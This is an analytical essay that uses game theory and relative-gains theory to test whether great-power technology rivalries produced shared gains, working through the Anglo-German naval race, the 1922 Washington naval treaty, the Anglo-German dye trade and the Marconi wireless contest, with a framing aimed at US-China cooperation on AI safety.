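# Did technology rivalries between great powers end in shared gains? The historical evidence and what it implies for US-China cooperation on AI safety

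## What counts as a shared gain, and how each rivalry is judged

A technology rivalry is a sustained contest in which two states treat a lead in some technology as a matter of national power. Britain and Germany had one over battleships before 1914, the United States and the Soviet Union had several during the Cold War, and the United States and Japan quarrelled over memory chips in the 1980s although they were allies. The United States and China now have one over artificial intelligence. Governments in these rivalries spend heavily, often restrict what their firms may sell to the other side, and tend to see the rival's progress as their own loss. Some rivalries still left both countries with something useful, and in a few the rivals ended up working together. How often these outcomes occurred, and why, bears on whether Washington and Beijing can cooperate on AI safety, the work of keeping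 AI systems from causing serious harm.

An outcome is a shared gain if it leaves both rivals better off than they would have been without the contest or deal. Two countries may both grow richer during a rivalry without meeting this test, because most countries grow richer over a few decades whatever their rivals do.

Rivals can reach a shared gain by three routes. The first is spillover, a benefit from one side's investment that reaches others without any agreement. For example, a government pays for research to get ahead, its scientists publish, and engineers in the rival country read the papers. The second is trade, in which firms in one country sell the other something it would have made worse or at higher cost. Governments have to allow the sale, but they don't need a joint policy on the technology. W. W. Norton's *Interactions*, a textbook chapter on international politics, gives the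 open trading system as an example. China grew by exporting cheap manufactured goods, and American exporters, multinational firms and consumers gained too, while some American workers lost their jobs.

The third route is a negotiated gain, which exists only because the rivals agreed on something, such as a limit, a standard or a joint project. The textbook illustrates this with two states that have $200 each under their present policies but could have $1,000 between them if they adjusted those policies together. Any arrangement that gives each state more than $200 is a shared gain. The extra $600 can be divided in many ways, so the states still have to settle who gets how much.

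How a shared gain came about affects what it is evidence of. Knowledge spreads across borders whether or not governments trust each other, so a rivalry with many spillovers is weak evidence that the two governments could have agreed on anything.

### Compared with what, until when, and for whom

Every verdict on a rivalry depends on a judgement of what would probably have happened without the event being assessed. In 1993 China and India signed an agreement that reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border, which China had largely imposed in 1962. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, counts this as a loss for India because India got less than it wanted. That is right if the agreement is compared with India's claims, but both countries gained if it is compared with another border war.

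Arms races show the same problem more sharply. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) models two states that choose in each period whether to build a unit of weapons and then whether to attack. Weapons accumulate over time, and in the simplest version an attacker wins if it has at least *m* times as many as the defender. Two equally matched states that value conquest enough, relative to the cost of building, keep arming until neither could win by adding one unit while the other stood still. Each then has the smallest whole number of units above 1/(*m* − 1). If an attacker needs three times as many weapons, each side stops after one unit; at 1.5 times, after three; at 1.1 times, after eleven. In a richer version the states may instead fight at the outset, because the build-up to a stable balance would cost too much. The eleven units are therefore a waste compared with neither side arming, but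 a gain compared with war at the outset.

The choice of end date can also reverse the verdict on a rivalry. Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other in 1913 and were at war a year later. A later end date can also make a rivalry look better, since a military programme that looks like waste after five years may have civilian uses that take decades to arrive. Where the verdict changes with the date, the report should give both verdicts.

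Whether a rivalry ended in shared gains also depends on whose gains count. "Britain" or "Japan" may mean a government, a few firms or several million consumers, and one of these can gain while another loses. The textbook illustrates the problem with friends who pool their money for a party and keep the neighbours awake, and with firms that lobby jointly for protection and so raise prices for everybody else. Two rival governments could likewise strike a bargain that benefits both of them at the expense of buyers in third countries.

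### When the rival gains more

Even a deal that would make both sides better off can fail, because governments also care about relative gains: how much one side benefits compared with its rival, as opposed to how much it benefits in itself. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, gave this worry its standard form. Grieco drew on the realist school of international relations, which starts from the fact that no authority stands above states to protect them. Kenneth Waltz, the school's leading theorist, had argued that insecure states must ask of any joint gain, "Who will gain more?" If the split is two to one, the side with the larger share may use it to damage or destroy the other. Grieco did not think that all states want to dominate. They fear that others will pull ahead, and that is enough. The formula is:

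U = V − k(W − V)

Here U is the value a state places on a deal, V is its own payoff, W is the rival's payoff, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between the two payoffs. Grieco took k to be greater than zero even between allies, and larger between adversaries.

If a deal is worth 10 to one state and 14 to its rival, the first state values it at 10 − 4k, where k is how much it cares about the gap. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, reads the formula to mean that a state accepts any deal with a value above zero. On that reading, the first state signs if k is below 2.5 and refuses if k is above. The rival values the deal at 14 + 4k, so the more it cares about the gap, the more it likes the deal. Only the side that gains less therefore has a reason to refuse, and a side-payment can remove that reason. If the rival hands over one unit, the split becomes 11 to 13 and the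 first state signs for any k below 5.5. If it hands over two, the gains are equal and k no longer matters. Grieco's notes record real side-payments. Italy and Ireland received special subsidies for joining the European Monetary System, and Sweden offered most of the money for a Nordic development bank partly to draw Norway into a regional economic arrangement. These were friendly countries, and buying off an enemy is harder to defend at home.

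Lieshout found two faults in Grieco's formula. The first is that it is milder than Grieco's prose, in which a state turns down cooperation if its partner gains relatively more. Under the formula, a state offered 25 against a partner's 60 still accepts if k is 0.7, since 25 − 0.7 × 35 leaves 0.5. The second and more serious fault is that the formula leaves out the status quo. A state that hates the terms of an alliance may still join it to escape destruction by a common enemy. In the worked example, if both states would spend 6 on weapons that cancel out without the deal, refusal is worth −6 to each, and the first state should sign for any k below 4 instead of 2.5. A state's sensitivity to the gap therefore matters less when the alternative is bad for both.

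Robert Powell replied to Grieco that the debate had confused a cause with an effect. As the 2024 blog post summarises his argument, how much a state minds a gap in gains depends on its security environment, so the size of k is something to explain. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives two conditions that must both hold for relative gains to block a deal that would help both sides. The states must be unable to promise that the one that gains more will not use its new strength for extortion later, and they must be unable to divide the gains in a way that preserves the present balance of bargaining power. Fearon observed that realists had not explained when the second condition should hold.

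In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), Duncan Snidal accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but showed that the effect weakens when there are more, because a state that refuses a profitable deal with one competitor falls behind the others that take theirs. In a published exchange (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal added a further proof. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argued that Snidal's result rests on two hidden and inaccurate assumptions.

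The dispute is narrower for technology rivalries. Two of the liberal scholars Grieco criticised had already allowed exceptions, Robert Keohane for contests over status and Charles Lipson for security relationships. A contest in which two governments treat a technology as national power is close to both. So if relative gains matter anywhere, they should matter here, and a deal that rivals struck despite them is more informative than one between friends.

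### Two games that rivals may be playing

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, distinguishes two reasons rivals fail to cooperate. The better known is the prisoner's dilemma. In the textbook version, a prosecutor tempts two suspects to inform on each other. Here the same payoffs apply to two states, A and B, deciding whether to build a weapon. Each cell gives A's payoff first, then B's.

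| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | −1, −1 | −10, 0 |
| A builds | 0, −10 | −5, −5 |

A does better by building whether B holds back (0 instead of −1) or builds (−5 instead of −10). The same is true for B, so both build and get −5, when they could have had −1 by both holding back. Promising to hold back doesn't change this, because each side would break the promise even if it were certain that the other would keep it.

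The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Changing one payoff, that of the state that builds alone, is enough to produce it:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | −1, −1 | −10, −2 |
| A builds | −2, −10 | −5, −5 |

Now a state that trusts its rival to hold back wants to hold back too, since −1 is better than −2. But a state that doubts its rival still builds. With these numbers, A should hold back only if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is above five in six.

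The two games lead to different predictions about talks. In a prisoner's dilemma, talks should focus on verification, meaning how each side checks that the other is keeping an agreement, and on what happens to a side that cheats. An agreement can last if the rivals meet repeatedly and each can punish the other. Over three rounds, each side loses 15 if both build and 3 if both hold back. According to the blog post, if one side can eliminate the other, there is no next round and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, reassurance alone can make talks succeed. Visits, shared data and open demonstrations of restraint may be enough, and once both sides hold back, neither wants to start building.

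Concern for relative gains can turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Under Grieco's formula, building alone in the stag hunt is worth −2 + 8k, where k is the weight a state puts on relative gains. This beats the −1 of mutual restraint once k exceeds one eighth. The threshold is that low because the state that holds back alone loses so much in this example. Below the threshold, mutual restraint can still hold, which fits Snidal's finding that relative gains do much less harm when the original game was not a prisoner's dilemma.

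Both tables leave out bargaining over a treaty's terms. Fearon's 1998 article points out that there is nearly always more than one possible treaty, and that rivals must choose one before they can worry about enforcing it. A state that expects a treaty to last has more reason to hold out for good terms, so a long future together can delay a deal even though it makes cheating less attractive. In Fearon's example, the early Cold War, worries about monitoring did limit arms talks in the 1950s, but Secretary of State John Foster Dulles also thought in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not keep up and that the United States should not give away its advantage for little in return. Failed talks therefore don't prove that fear of cheating was the obstacle.

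### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply to every rivalry:

1. Who gained, and compared with what?
2. What did the rivals agree on, if anything?
3. What did the contest cost?
4. How did it end?

We judge each rivalry by who gained, how the gains came about, what the rivalry cost and how it ended. We count gains to governments, firms, consumers and third countries separately. We also distinguish negotiated gains from spillovers and trade, and examine how each side checked on the other. Costs include money, lives and the work that the engineers would otherwise have done, which is the hardest to estimate. A rivalry may end in a treaty, a war, the collapse of one side or a loss of interest.

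The six historical cases are famous ones, not a random sample. Historians write more about races that ended in a war or a moon landing than about those that petered out. The cases are also not independent of one another, since they involve only three pairs of countries: Britain and Germany twice, the United States and the Soviet Union three times, and the United States and Japan once. Fearon's article describes a further bias in the agreements that exist. Rivals bargain seriously where they expect to be able to enforce the result, so existing treaties make enforcement look easier than it was across all the issues on which rivals might have agreed. Fearon's remedy is to sample whole issue areas, including those where talks failed or never began. The six cases do include several that produced little or no agreement. Six cases can show how a shared gain came about, but estimating how often it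 happens requires base rates from much larger sets of rivalries.

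## The Anglo-German naval race, 1898-1914, and the naval treaty of 1922

In the 1890s Britain had the largest navy in the world. From 1889 its governments aimed at a "two-power standard", a fleet at least as strong as the next two combined. Germany had the strongest army in Europe and a modest navy. Between 1898 and 1914 Germany built a battle fleet to put pressure on Britain, Britain outbuilt it, several rounds of talks on a limit failed, and the two countries went to war. In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty limiting battleships. Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, close to the proportion of its own fleet that Britain had been prepared to let Germany reach in 1912, so the ratio alone can't explain why the 1922 negotiation succeeded and the earlier talks failed.

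### The risk fleet

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, head of the Imperial Naval Office, planned the German fleet with the backing of Kaiser Wilhelm II. He did not expect to match the Royal Navy. Under his "risk theory", Germany needed only enough ships to inflict unacceptable losses on Britain even if Britain won. Many naval strategists of the time thought that a fleet two-thirds the size of its opponent had an even chance in battle, so Tirpitz aimed for two German capital ships for every three British. (Capital ships were battleships and, later, the faster and more lightly armoured battle cruisers.) Seligmann (2016), in *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage*, explains that 60 German battleships would force Britain to have at least 90, which Tirpitz thought Britain could neither pay for nor crew. In terms of Fearon's arming model, Tirpitz took *m*, the advantage an attacker needs, to be 1.5.

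He also wanted the fleet to coerce Britain into accepting Germany as an equal world empire, according to Dirk Bönker's entry on the naval race in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Giving up ships in a treaty would have meant giving up his means of coercion.

The Reichstag, Germany's parliament, passed a Navy Law in 1898 that provided for 19 battleships, and a second in 1900 that set a target of 38 within seventeen years. Echevarria (2015), in *Strategy and Arms Races*, identifies three errors in Tirpitz's planning. Tirpitz expected German yards to build two ships for every three British, but the British shipbuilding industry was too big. He expected Britain to find no naval allies, but it allied with Japan in 1902 and settled its disputes with Russia in 1907, which reduced its need for fleets in distant waters. He also did not allow for the German army's demands on the same budget.

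### HMS *Dreadnought* and the scare of 1909

Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in February 1906. She had ten 12-inch guns where earlier battleships typically had four, and she displaced 18,000 tons instead of 12,000. Her steam turbines gave her a top speed of 21 knots instead of 18. Older battleships lost much of their value, and the Royal Navy had the most to lose. Britain built *Dreadnought* with more rivals than Germany in mind. Eric Dorn Brose attributes her design to Britain's need to stay flexible against all possible enemies (*Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*, 1914-1918-online), and Bönker finds that fears of France and Russia drove British building until well after 1906.

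Germany decided to follow, and the Reichstag added six large cruisers to the programme in June 1906 and four battleships in April 1908. German yards were then to start four capital ships a year instead of three. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the British navy, told the House of Commons that the two amendments raised Germany's planned average spending for 1908-1917 from £11.3 million to £20.4 million a year, or about £91 million more over the decade (Hansard, 1911).

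Parliament paid for only two capital ships in 1908-09, which left Britain with twelve built or building against Germany's ten. In 1909 British politicians suspected that Germany was secretly building ahead of its published schedule. Germans feared that the Royal Navy would arrive without warning and destroy their new fleet in harbour, as it had destroyed the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in the Napoleonic Wars. Parliament authorised eight ships for 1909-10. According to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare, Britain would have cancelled four of them if Germany had agreed to negotiate an end to the race. No agreement followed, and Britain built all eight.

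Historians count the resulting fleets in different ways.

| What is counted | Britain | Germany | German ships per 100 British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships built or building, 1904 (Brose) | 39 | 24 | 62 |
| Dreadnoughts and battle cruisers completed, 1914-15 (Brose) | 34 | 22 | 65 |
| The same, with ships laid down or budgeted (Brose) | 37 | 26 | 70 |
| Dreadnoughts and battle cruisers built or building, 1914 (Bönker) | 45 | 26 | 58 |
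| All capital ships, old types included (Echevarria) | 103 | 46 | 45 |

Brose and Bönker give the same total for Germany's new types of ship but differ by eight on Britain's. By either count, Germany ended roughly where it had stood relative to Britain in 1904. It came near Tirpitz's two-thirds ratio in modern ships but got none of the political results the ratio was supposed to bring.

### What the two budgets bore

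In 1904 Britain spent £36.8 million on its navy and Germany £10.7 million. By 1913, on Brose's figures, British spending had risen by a third to £48.8 million, and German spending had more than doubled to £23.8 million. These totals exaggerate the British advantage, since Britain's included pensions and the higher pay of volunteer crews. Winston Churchill, McKenna's successor, put the 1911-12 estimates without such items at £36.25 million for Britain and £21.5 million for Germany (Hansard, 1912). The gap in spending on new ships was narrower still. By McKenna's figures, Britain spent £34.5 million and Germany £29.4 million over the three years to 1911.

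McKenna also reported that net British naval spending, including works paid for by loans, was £39.6 million in 1904-05 and an estimated £39.3 million in 1910-11. Britain was therefore spending no more on its navy in the middle of the dreadnought race than before it began, partly because the Admiralty had taken older ships out of commission, though spending rose steeply later.

Britain also found the money more easily. It could tax incomes and wealth nationally, and the Liberal government raised those taxes in the "People's Budget" of 1909, which set off a constitutional crisis. In 1912 Churchill credited that budget with paying for the fleet without further taxes or borrowing (Hansard, *Navy Estimates, 1912-13*). The German government could tax only consumption until 1913, so it borrowed half the cost of its new dreadnoughts. It also had to fund its army, on which spending rose from £52.1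 million in 1912 to £78.3 million in 1913, while the shipbuilding budget fell by 15 per cent after 1911. Germany's treasury secretary resigned in 1912 rather than accept more naval spending (Maurer, 2014).

Shipyards and arms firms in both countries benefited from the naval race, but the two states did not. Britain spent more to keep a lead it already had, and Germany spent more on a fleet that turned Britain, its strongest potential partner, into an opponent.

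### Talks about a limit, 1908-1912

Britain and Germany talked on and off from 1908 but disagreed about whose concession should come first. In 1909 Germany offered to slow its shipbuilding if Britain would first promise to stay neutral in any war on the Continent. Britain wanted the slowdown first, and it would not give a promise that left Germany free to defeat France and Russia.

A crisis over Morocco in 1911, in which Britain sided with France against Germany, persuaded the British and German governments to try again. Albert Ballin, a Hamburg shipping magnate, and Sir Ernest Cassel, a London banker, arranged a meeting, and Richard Haldane, the British war minister, reached Berlin on 8 February 1912 for exploratory talks. He had no authority to sign anything.

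Haldane told the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, that Britain had no secret military treaties but would not stand aside if Germany attacked France. He also said that Britain would lay down two ships for each one Germany added to its programme. The next day he met the Kaiser and Tirpitz. Tirpitz wanted a commitment on Britain's own shipbuilding, and Haldane refused. They got round this by leaving ships out of the agreement. Instead, the Kaiser would announce that, since relations had improved, Germany would delay its next navy law and spread the ships over a longer period.

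German leaders interpreted the visit in conflicting ways. *Doomed to failure* (2014), a chapter in a biography of Wilhelm II, describes the chancellor promising the Kaiser both "a great colonial empire" made from Portuguese, Dutch and Belgian possessions and a split between Britain and its friends. The Kaiser thought the British approach proved that his fleet had frightened London, while Tirpitz thought it was a trick to undermine the fleet.

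In return, Bethmann Hollweg wanted a treaty clause under which, if either country became "entangled" in a war with other powers, the other would observe at least benevolent neutrality and try to keep the war from spreading. Existing treaties would stand, but neither side could make new ones that conflicted with the pledge. Haldane saw at once that the clause would prevent Britain from helping France if Germany attacked the Channel ports. He took home a copy of the draft navy law that the Kaiser had given him, and the Admiralty found it far more expansionist than expected.

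The British Cabinet offered to promise that Britain would not make an unprovoked attack on Germany or join a combination that aimed at one. Germany wanted a promise about what Britain would do in a war that others had started, and on 18 March Bethmann Hollweg rejected the British text as worthless for his purpose. Langhorne (1971), in *The Naval Question in Anglo-German Relations, 1912–1914*, calls the British offer a very real concession and the closest Britain would come to neutrality.

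### Could the talks have worked?

Bönker holds that the Anglo-German naval talks had no chance of success. Neither side would accept a deal to its disadvantage, and Tirpitz had a veto in practice because the Kaiser sided with him whenever he disagreed with the chancellor over arms. Langhorne reaches a similar view by a different argument, that the Germans only wanted unconditional British neutrality, which no British Cabinet could give.

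*Anglo-german Relations Prior to the Great War*, a university thesis on the Haldane mission, disputes that last point. It argues that Bethmann Hollweg first sought absolute neutrality but then accepted a formula that depended on who was the aggressor. Britain would have kept the right to help any country that Germany attacked or provoked. According to the thesis, the historians Sidney Fay, Paul Kennedy, Zara Steiner, Peter Padfield and Fritz Fischer missed this change and so made the chancellor look more rigid than he was.

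If this is right, Britain would have given up little on paper, but Foreign Office officials feared that any such pledge would make France and Russia doubt Britain. Sir Arthur Nicolson, the office's senior official, wrote in July 1912 that he was directing his "whole efforts" to preventing an understanding with Germany. It was also unclear who would decide which side was the aggressor. In 1914 Russia mobilised before Germany declared war on it, so Germany could have argued that the pledge applied.

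The thesis makes Bethmann Hollweg look more flexible, but it doesn't show he could have secured a limit on ships. He did not control the navy, and Germany went ahead with its new navy law in 1912. The thesis itself concludes that no agreement was possible while Britain held to the two-power standard and Germany to the risk theory. Bönker's verdict therefore looks right about a naval limit but less certain about a vaguer political agreement, which men on both sides were working to prevent.

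Britain and Germany were closer on ship numbers than their naval doctrines suggest. On the day of Bethmann Hollweg's rejection, Churchill told the Commons that Britain was no longer applying the two-power standard in its old form. It would instead keep a 60 per cent lead over Germany in dreadnoughts, or sixteen ships to ten. Tirpitz's ratio of two German ships to three British is equivalent to fifteen to ten, so against 30 German ships the two men differed by three British ships. Churchill did warn that the lead would have to grow as Britain's older battleships lost their value, and he promised two ships for every one Germany added beyond its existing naval law. Even so, a bargain over ships alone could have succeeded. Germany also sought British neutrality and recognition as a world power, and there was no room for agreement on those terms.

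### Churchill's naval holiday

In the same speech Churchill proposed that both countries skip a year of building capital ships. Germany planned three for 1913, and Britain would need five in reply. If Germany dropped its three, Britain would not build its five, and Germany would save between £6 million and £7 million. The scheme needed no treaty or inspectors. Britain normally started its ships after Germany had started its own, so it would lose nothing if Germany backed out.

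By Churchill's reasoning, the offer slightly favoured Germany. He argued that the difference in fleet size decides battles, and the British lead would have been two ships smaller if Britain had not built five ships and Germany had not built three. He repeated the offer in March 1913, with Britain skipping four ships and Germany two, and again that October, when he estimated that it would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years.

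Germany declined each time Britain suggested a naval holiday. The Kaiser sent word that one "would only be possible between allies". Tirpitz told a Reichstag committee in February 1914 that he had seen the idea only in the newspapers and that Germany would refuse it even if Britain proposed it formally. According to Maurer, Tirpitz objected because a pause might put shipyard workers out of their jobs and would encourage the many Reichstag members who already wanted to spend less. Tirpitz also didn't prefer mutual restraint to mutual building, because restraint would have kept Germany in second place and ended the pressure on Britain. His position therefore fits neither the prisoner's dilemma nor the stag hunt, which both assume that each side prefers mutual restraint.

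British opinion was not much warmer. Conservatives called the plan unworkable, and Sir Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office thought it dangerous to negotiate at all with such an unscrupulous adversary. It is unclear how serious Churchill was. The German ambassador reported that he was completely serious, but Bönker treats the later talk of naval holidays as propaganda. Churchill's letter to his colleagues in May 1914 supports a view between these two. He wrote that he did not expect agreement, but that a German refusal would help him defend naval spending against critics in his own party.

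He wrote that letter to get permission to meet Tirpitz at the Kiel regatta. Besides the holiday, he wanted to discuss limits on the size of ships, fewer warships in home waters, and mutual inspections, which he hoped would reduce spying on both sides. Foreign Secretary Sir Edward Grey and the prime minister refused to let him go.

### Did the race cause the war?

Bönker judges that the race was decided almost as soon as it started and did not cause the decision to go to war in 1914. Echevarria regards it as more an effect than a cause of great-power politics and dates its end to mid-1913. The Churchill Archives Centre is more cautious, accepting that Britain was in control of the situation by 1913 and that relations had improved, but noting that both sides kept building ships until the war and beyond it.

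Some naval historians argue that the Admiralty worried more about French and Russian cruisers on Britain's trade routes than about Germany, and used the German scare to get money. Seligmann finds this hard to reconcile with the Admiralty's orders. By August 1914 Britain had ordered 32 dreadnought battleships, and all of them faced Germany across the North Sea.

Brose makes the strongest claim for the naval race as a cause of the war. He argues that it drew Britain into the fighting between Austria, Russia, Germany and France, though it did not start that fighting, because a Germany that had beaten France and controlled the seas would have been too strong to contain. In early August 1914 Britain also seized two new dreadnoughts that its yards had built for Turkey, which angered Turkey and helped push it to Germany's side.

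The race was over by 1912 or 1913, but it could still have influenced the outbreak of war in 1914. Tirpitz feared in October 1913 that the whole fleet policy had been in vain, and his biographer Patrick Kelly reports him musing that Germany might have to "roll the dice" in a war. German generals likewise felt that time was running out to fight Russia's army, which concerned them more than ships did. The war began with a crisis in the Balkans and the plans of land armies, and could have begun without any dreadnoughts. The naval race had more bearing on Britain's entry. Britain had reason to defend Belgium and the Channel ports regardless of Germany's fleet, but fifteen years of naval competition had already pushed it towards France and Russia.

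### The Washington treaty

After the war, another building race was starting among the three strongest naval powers, Britain, the United States and Japan. They met in Washington in November 1921 with France and Italy, and in February 1922 the five signed a treaty that capped the total tonnage of each country's capital ships: 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. Apart from listed exceptions, including two new British ships, no country was to start a capital ship for ten years. This pause was longer and covered more countries than the naval holiday Churchill had proposed to Germany before the war.

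Japan accepted a limit of 60 per cent of the American total, less than the two-thirds Tirpitz had wanted and slightly less than the 62.5 per cent that Churchill's ratio implied for Germany. It did so partly because a race would have left it further behind. Its economy was 18 per cent the size of America's, and it had 55 per cent of America's capital ships at the start of the talks, according to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the delegation, also saw that a cap on Japan's fleet would shrink the American one. Lieshout's point about the status quo applies here, because Japan judged the deal against a race it would lose, while Tirpitz had still hoped that Britain would tire first.

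The other governments wanted to stop as well. According to the U.S. Navy's history of the period, voters in the United States, Britain, France and Italy were weary of high military spending, and politicians expected to benefit from a limit. The conference settled political disputes as well as ship limits. It ended Britain's alliance with Japan, which had worried the Americans. The United States, Britain and Japan also promised to build no new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands. This made it harder for the Americans or the British to attack Japan in its own waters, which helped Japan defend itself with its smaller fleet. No government asked another to stay out of its wars, as Germany had asked Britain to do in 1912.

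### How each side could check, and what the treaty saved

The 1922 treaty required each country to tell the others when it authorised, laid down and completed a replacement ship, and to give the ship's tonnage, length, beam and draught. It made no provision for inspectors (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). A battleship took two or three years to build in a large yard, so a navy could hardly hide one, and its rivals had time to respond if it tried.

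The rules for scrapping were just as specific. Within six months, the owner of a condemned ship had to remove its guns, ammunition, fire-control gear and radio, and either its side armour or its engines. Within eighteen months, the owner had to sink the ship, break it up or convert it into a target. Weight was harder to check than numbers, because foreign attachés could count ships but had no way to weigh them.

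The tonnage cap required the signatories to scrap more than 1.6 million tons of capital ships, according to Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025). The three largest navies together kept about 1.39 million tons. How much money this saved depends on how many of the unfinished ships they would have completed, but Churchill's 1913 figure of £12 million for four battleships works out to roughly £3 million each, before wartime inflation. The governments did not keep all of the savings, because the treaty limited the size and guns of cruisers but not their number, and the navies went on competing to build them.

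### Why it lapsed

In 1930 the powers met in London and put off new battleships until the end of 1936. By then the 1922 treaty had lost support in Japan, where one faction of the navy had never liked it. The president of the Naval Staff College, who advised the Japanese delegation in 1922, believed that war with the United States was inevitable and that Japan had to prepare for it as thoroughly as possible. Officers who shared this view gained influence after the army seized Manchuria in 1931, and Japan began to demand naval equality with Britain and the United States, but both countries refused.

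The 1922 treaty ran until 31 December 1936, and any of its five members could end it for all of them with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934.

Up to that point the three main signatories were better off than they would have been in a building race, so the treaty counts as a negotiated gain. That judgment is less clear once Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 is taken into account. Without the treaty's limits, the United States might have had more battleships and fortified bases in the western Pacific. These could have deterred Japan, or led it to attack before they were ready.

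## Anglo-German industrial rivalry and the contest over wireless telegraphy

During their naval arms race, Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers. In 1913 Britain bought about £80 million of goods from Germany. It sold Germany about £40 million of British products and another £20 million of goods it had imported from elsewhere. Its sales to Germany were worth more than it spent on its navy that year. John Maynard Keynes wrote in *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919) that before the war Britain sold more to Germany than to any country except India, and bought more from it than from any except the United States.

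German industry was also catching up. *Beijing's Bismarckian Ghosts* (Brunnermeier, Doshi and James, 2018) reports that German output was 67 per cent of Britain's in 1871 and had overtaken it by 1908. German income per head was still only 74 per cent of the British level in 1913, but Germany had about 65 million people to Britain's 46 million. Britain's own output more than doubled over the period, so its decline was only relative.

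The knowledge and goods that passed between Britain and Germany are better evidence of shared gains than growth in both countries, which does not prove that either owed its growth to the other. In the 1830s the steelmaker Alfred Krupp toured British ironworks disguised as a travelling aristocrat, and Prussia had earlier hired the brother of a leading British ironmaster to run a royal works. Germany then built up its universities with state money and took the lead in chemistry and physics. German scientists won 33 of the 100 science Nobel prizes awarded between 1901 and 1932, compared with 18 for British scientists, and by then British industry had as much to learn from Germany as Germany had earlier learned from Britain.

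### "Made in Germany"

Many in Britain saw the German advance as cheating. Sheffield cutlers complained that German makers were stamping cheap knives with the name "Sheffield", and in 1887 Parliament passed the Merchandise Marks Act. The Act banned false descriptions of goods and required foreign products that carried a British name or trade mark to show where they came from. The labels also showed British shoppers how much they were buying from Germany, which the cutlers had not intended.

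Ernest Williams's book *Made in Germany* (1896) took readers through an ordinary British home and pointed out the German toys in the nursery and the German piano in the drawing room. Williams, a journalist, wanted tariffs, but free traders answered that a richer Germany bought more from Britain. From 1903 Joseph Chamberlain, a Birmingham politician and former minister, campaigned for tariffs and warned that Britain had lost its sugar and silk industries and that iron, wool and cotton were under threat. Voters elected a free-trade government in 1906, and the British market stayed open to German goods until the war. Brunnermeier and colleagues use British tariffs as a warning against fighting a rising rival with trade barriers, but before 1914 the alarm over German competition produced only speeches and labels on foreign goods. Britain did not adopt a general tariff until 1932, under Chamberlain's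 son Neville.

### Dyes

Synthetic dyes show how much the two economies depended on each other. William Perkin, an eighteen-year-old student in London, made the first commercially successful one, a purple called mauve, from coal tar in 1856. His German teacher, August Wilhelm Hofmann, ran the Royal College of Chemistry until he went home in 1865. German firms such as BASF, Bayer and Hoechst hired far more trained chemists than British firms did, and they took over the industry. BASF began selling synthetic indigo in 1897, after nearly two decades of work.

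By 1913 German firms made more than four fifths of the world's synthetic dyes, and British mills imported roughly the same share of what they used. These imports cost about £2 million a year, a tiny sum beside the value of the cloth. The trade produced a shared gain, since British cloth exporters got better and cheaper dyes than British chemists could supply, and the German firms gained a large market. British dye makers lost, and so did the indigo growers of British India, whose exports collapsed after 1897.

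The war stopped the dye trade in August 1914. British mills ran short, and the army had trouble dyeing its khaki uniforms. Parliament let the Board of Trade suspend enemy firms' patents and license them to British firms, and in 1915 the government invested in a new company, British Dyes. British chemists could not learn how to run the processes from the patents, because German firms had drafted them to protect their inventions while revealing little about how to get a good yield. This was tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together because written specifications cannot convey it.

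The United States also licensed German patents to its own firms. Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena's *Compulsory Licensing* (2012) compared nearly 130,000 chemical inventions and found that Americans patented about 20 per cent more in the fields where their firms had received German licences, though most of the increase took years to appear. The German firms never recovered their old dominance, and from 1921 Britain banned most dye imports for ten years. The dye trade had looked good for both Britain and Germany in 1913, but by 1916 Britain's small savings had left it dependent on an enemy for dyes, and Germany was losing an industry it had led.

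### Marconi's closed network

Neither Britain nor Germany was willing to leave wireless telegraphy, which sent Morse code by radio waves, to the other. The Italian inventor Guglielmo Marconi founded his company in London in 1897. William Preece, the chief engineer of the British Post Office, invited Adolf Slaby, a Berlin professor, to watch Marconi's trials. Slaby went home, rebuilt the apparatus and showed it to Kaiser Wilhelm II that same year. *100 Years of Wireless Telephony in Germany* notes that this could be seen as espionage, though Slaby had come as a guest.

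Marconi protected his lead with a rule called non-intercommunication, under which his stations would not exchange messages with equipment from any other maker. Each ship that carried a Marconi set therefore made the next shipowner more likely to want one, and German liners chose Marconi over German equipment to keep contact with the shore. Balbi recounts in *How Marconi Shaped the Italian Wireless Policy* that the Kaiser's brother once crossed the Atlantic on a ship with German apparatus and could not reach the stations on either side. Marconi defended the rule in a 1904 letter to the Italian government, arguing that it was technically impossible for different systems to work together, that his rivals' sets were copies of his own, and that his contracts with Lloyd's and the British navy contained the same clause.

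German officials believed the British state was behind the Marconi company. British firms and their partners already ran most of the world's undersea telegraph cables, and Britain had censored messages from South Africa during the Boer War of 1899-1902. Tworek (2016) argues in *How Not to Build a World Wireless Network* that the Germans misread the cable business. Most cables belonged to private companies, many of them Anglo-American, and the British government controlled only the right to land them on its territory. The German fear was still reasonable, because private ownership of the cables would not protect Germany in wartime.

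The Kaiser pushed two German manufacturers, Siemens & Halske and AEG, to merge their wireless businesses, arguing that their rivalry gave Marconi a chance at a worldwide monopoly. The merged company, Telefunken, started in 1903. According to Tworek, government contracts supplied 70 to 80 per cent of its revenue in its early years.

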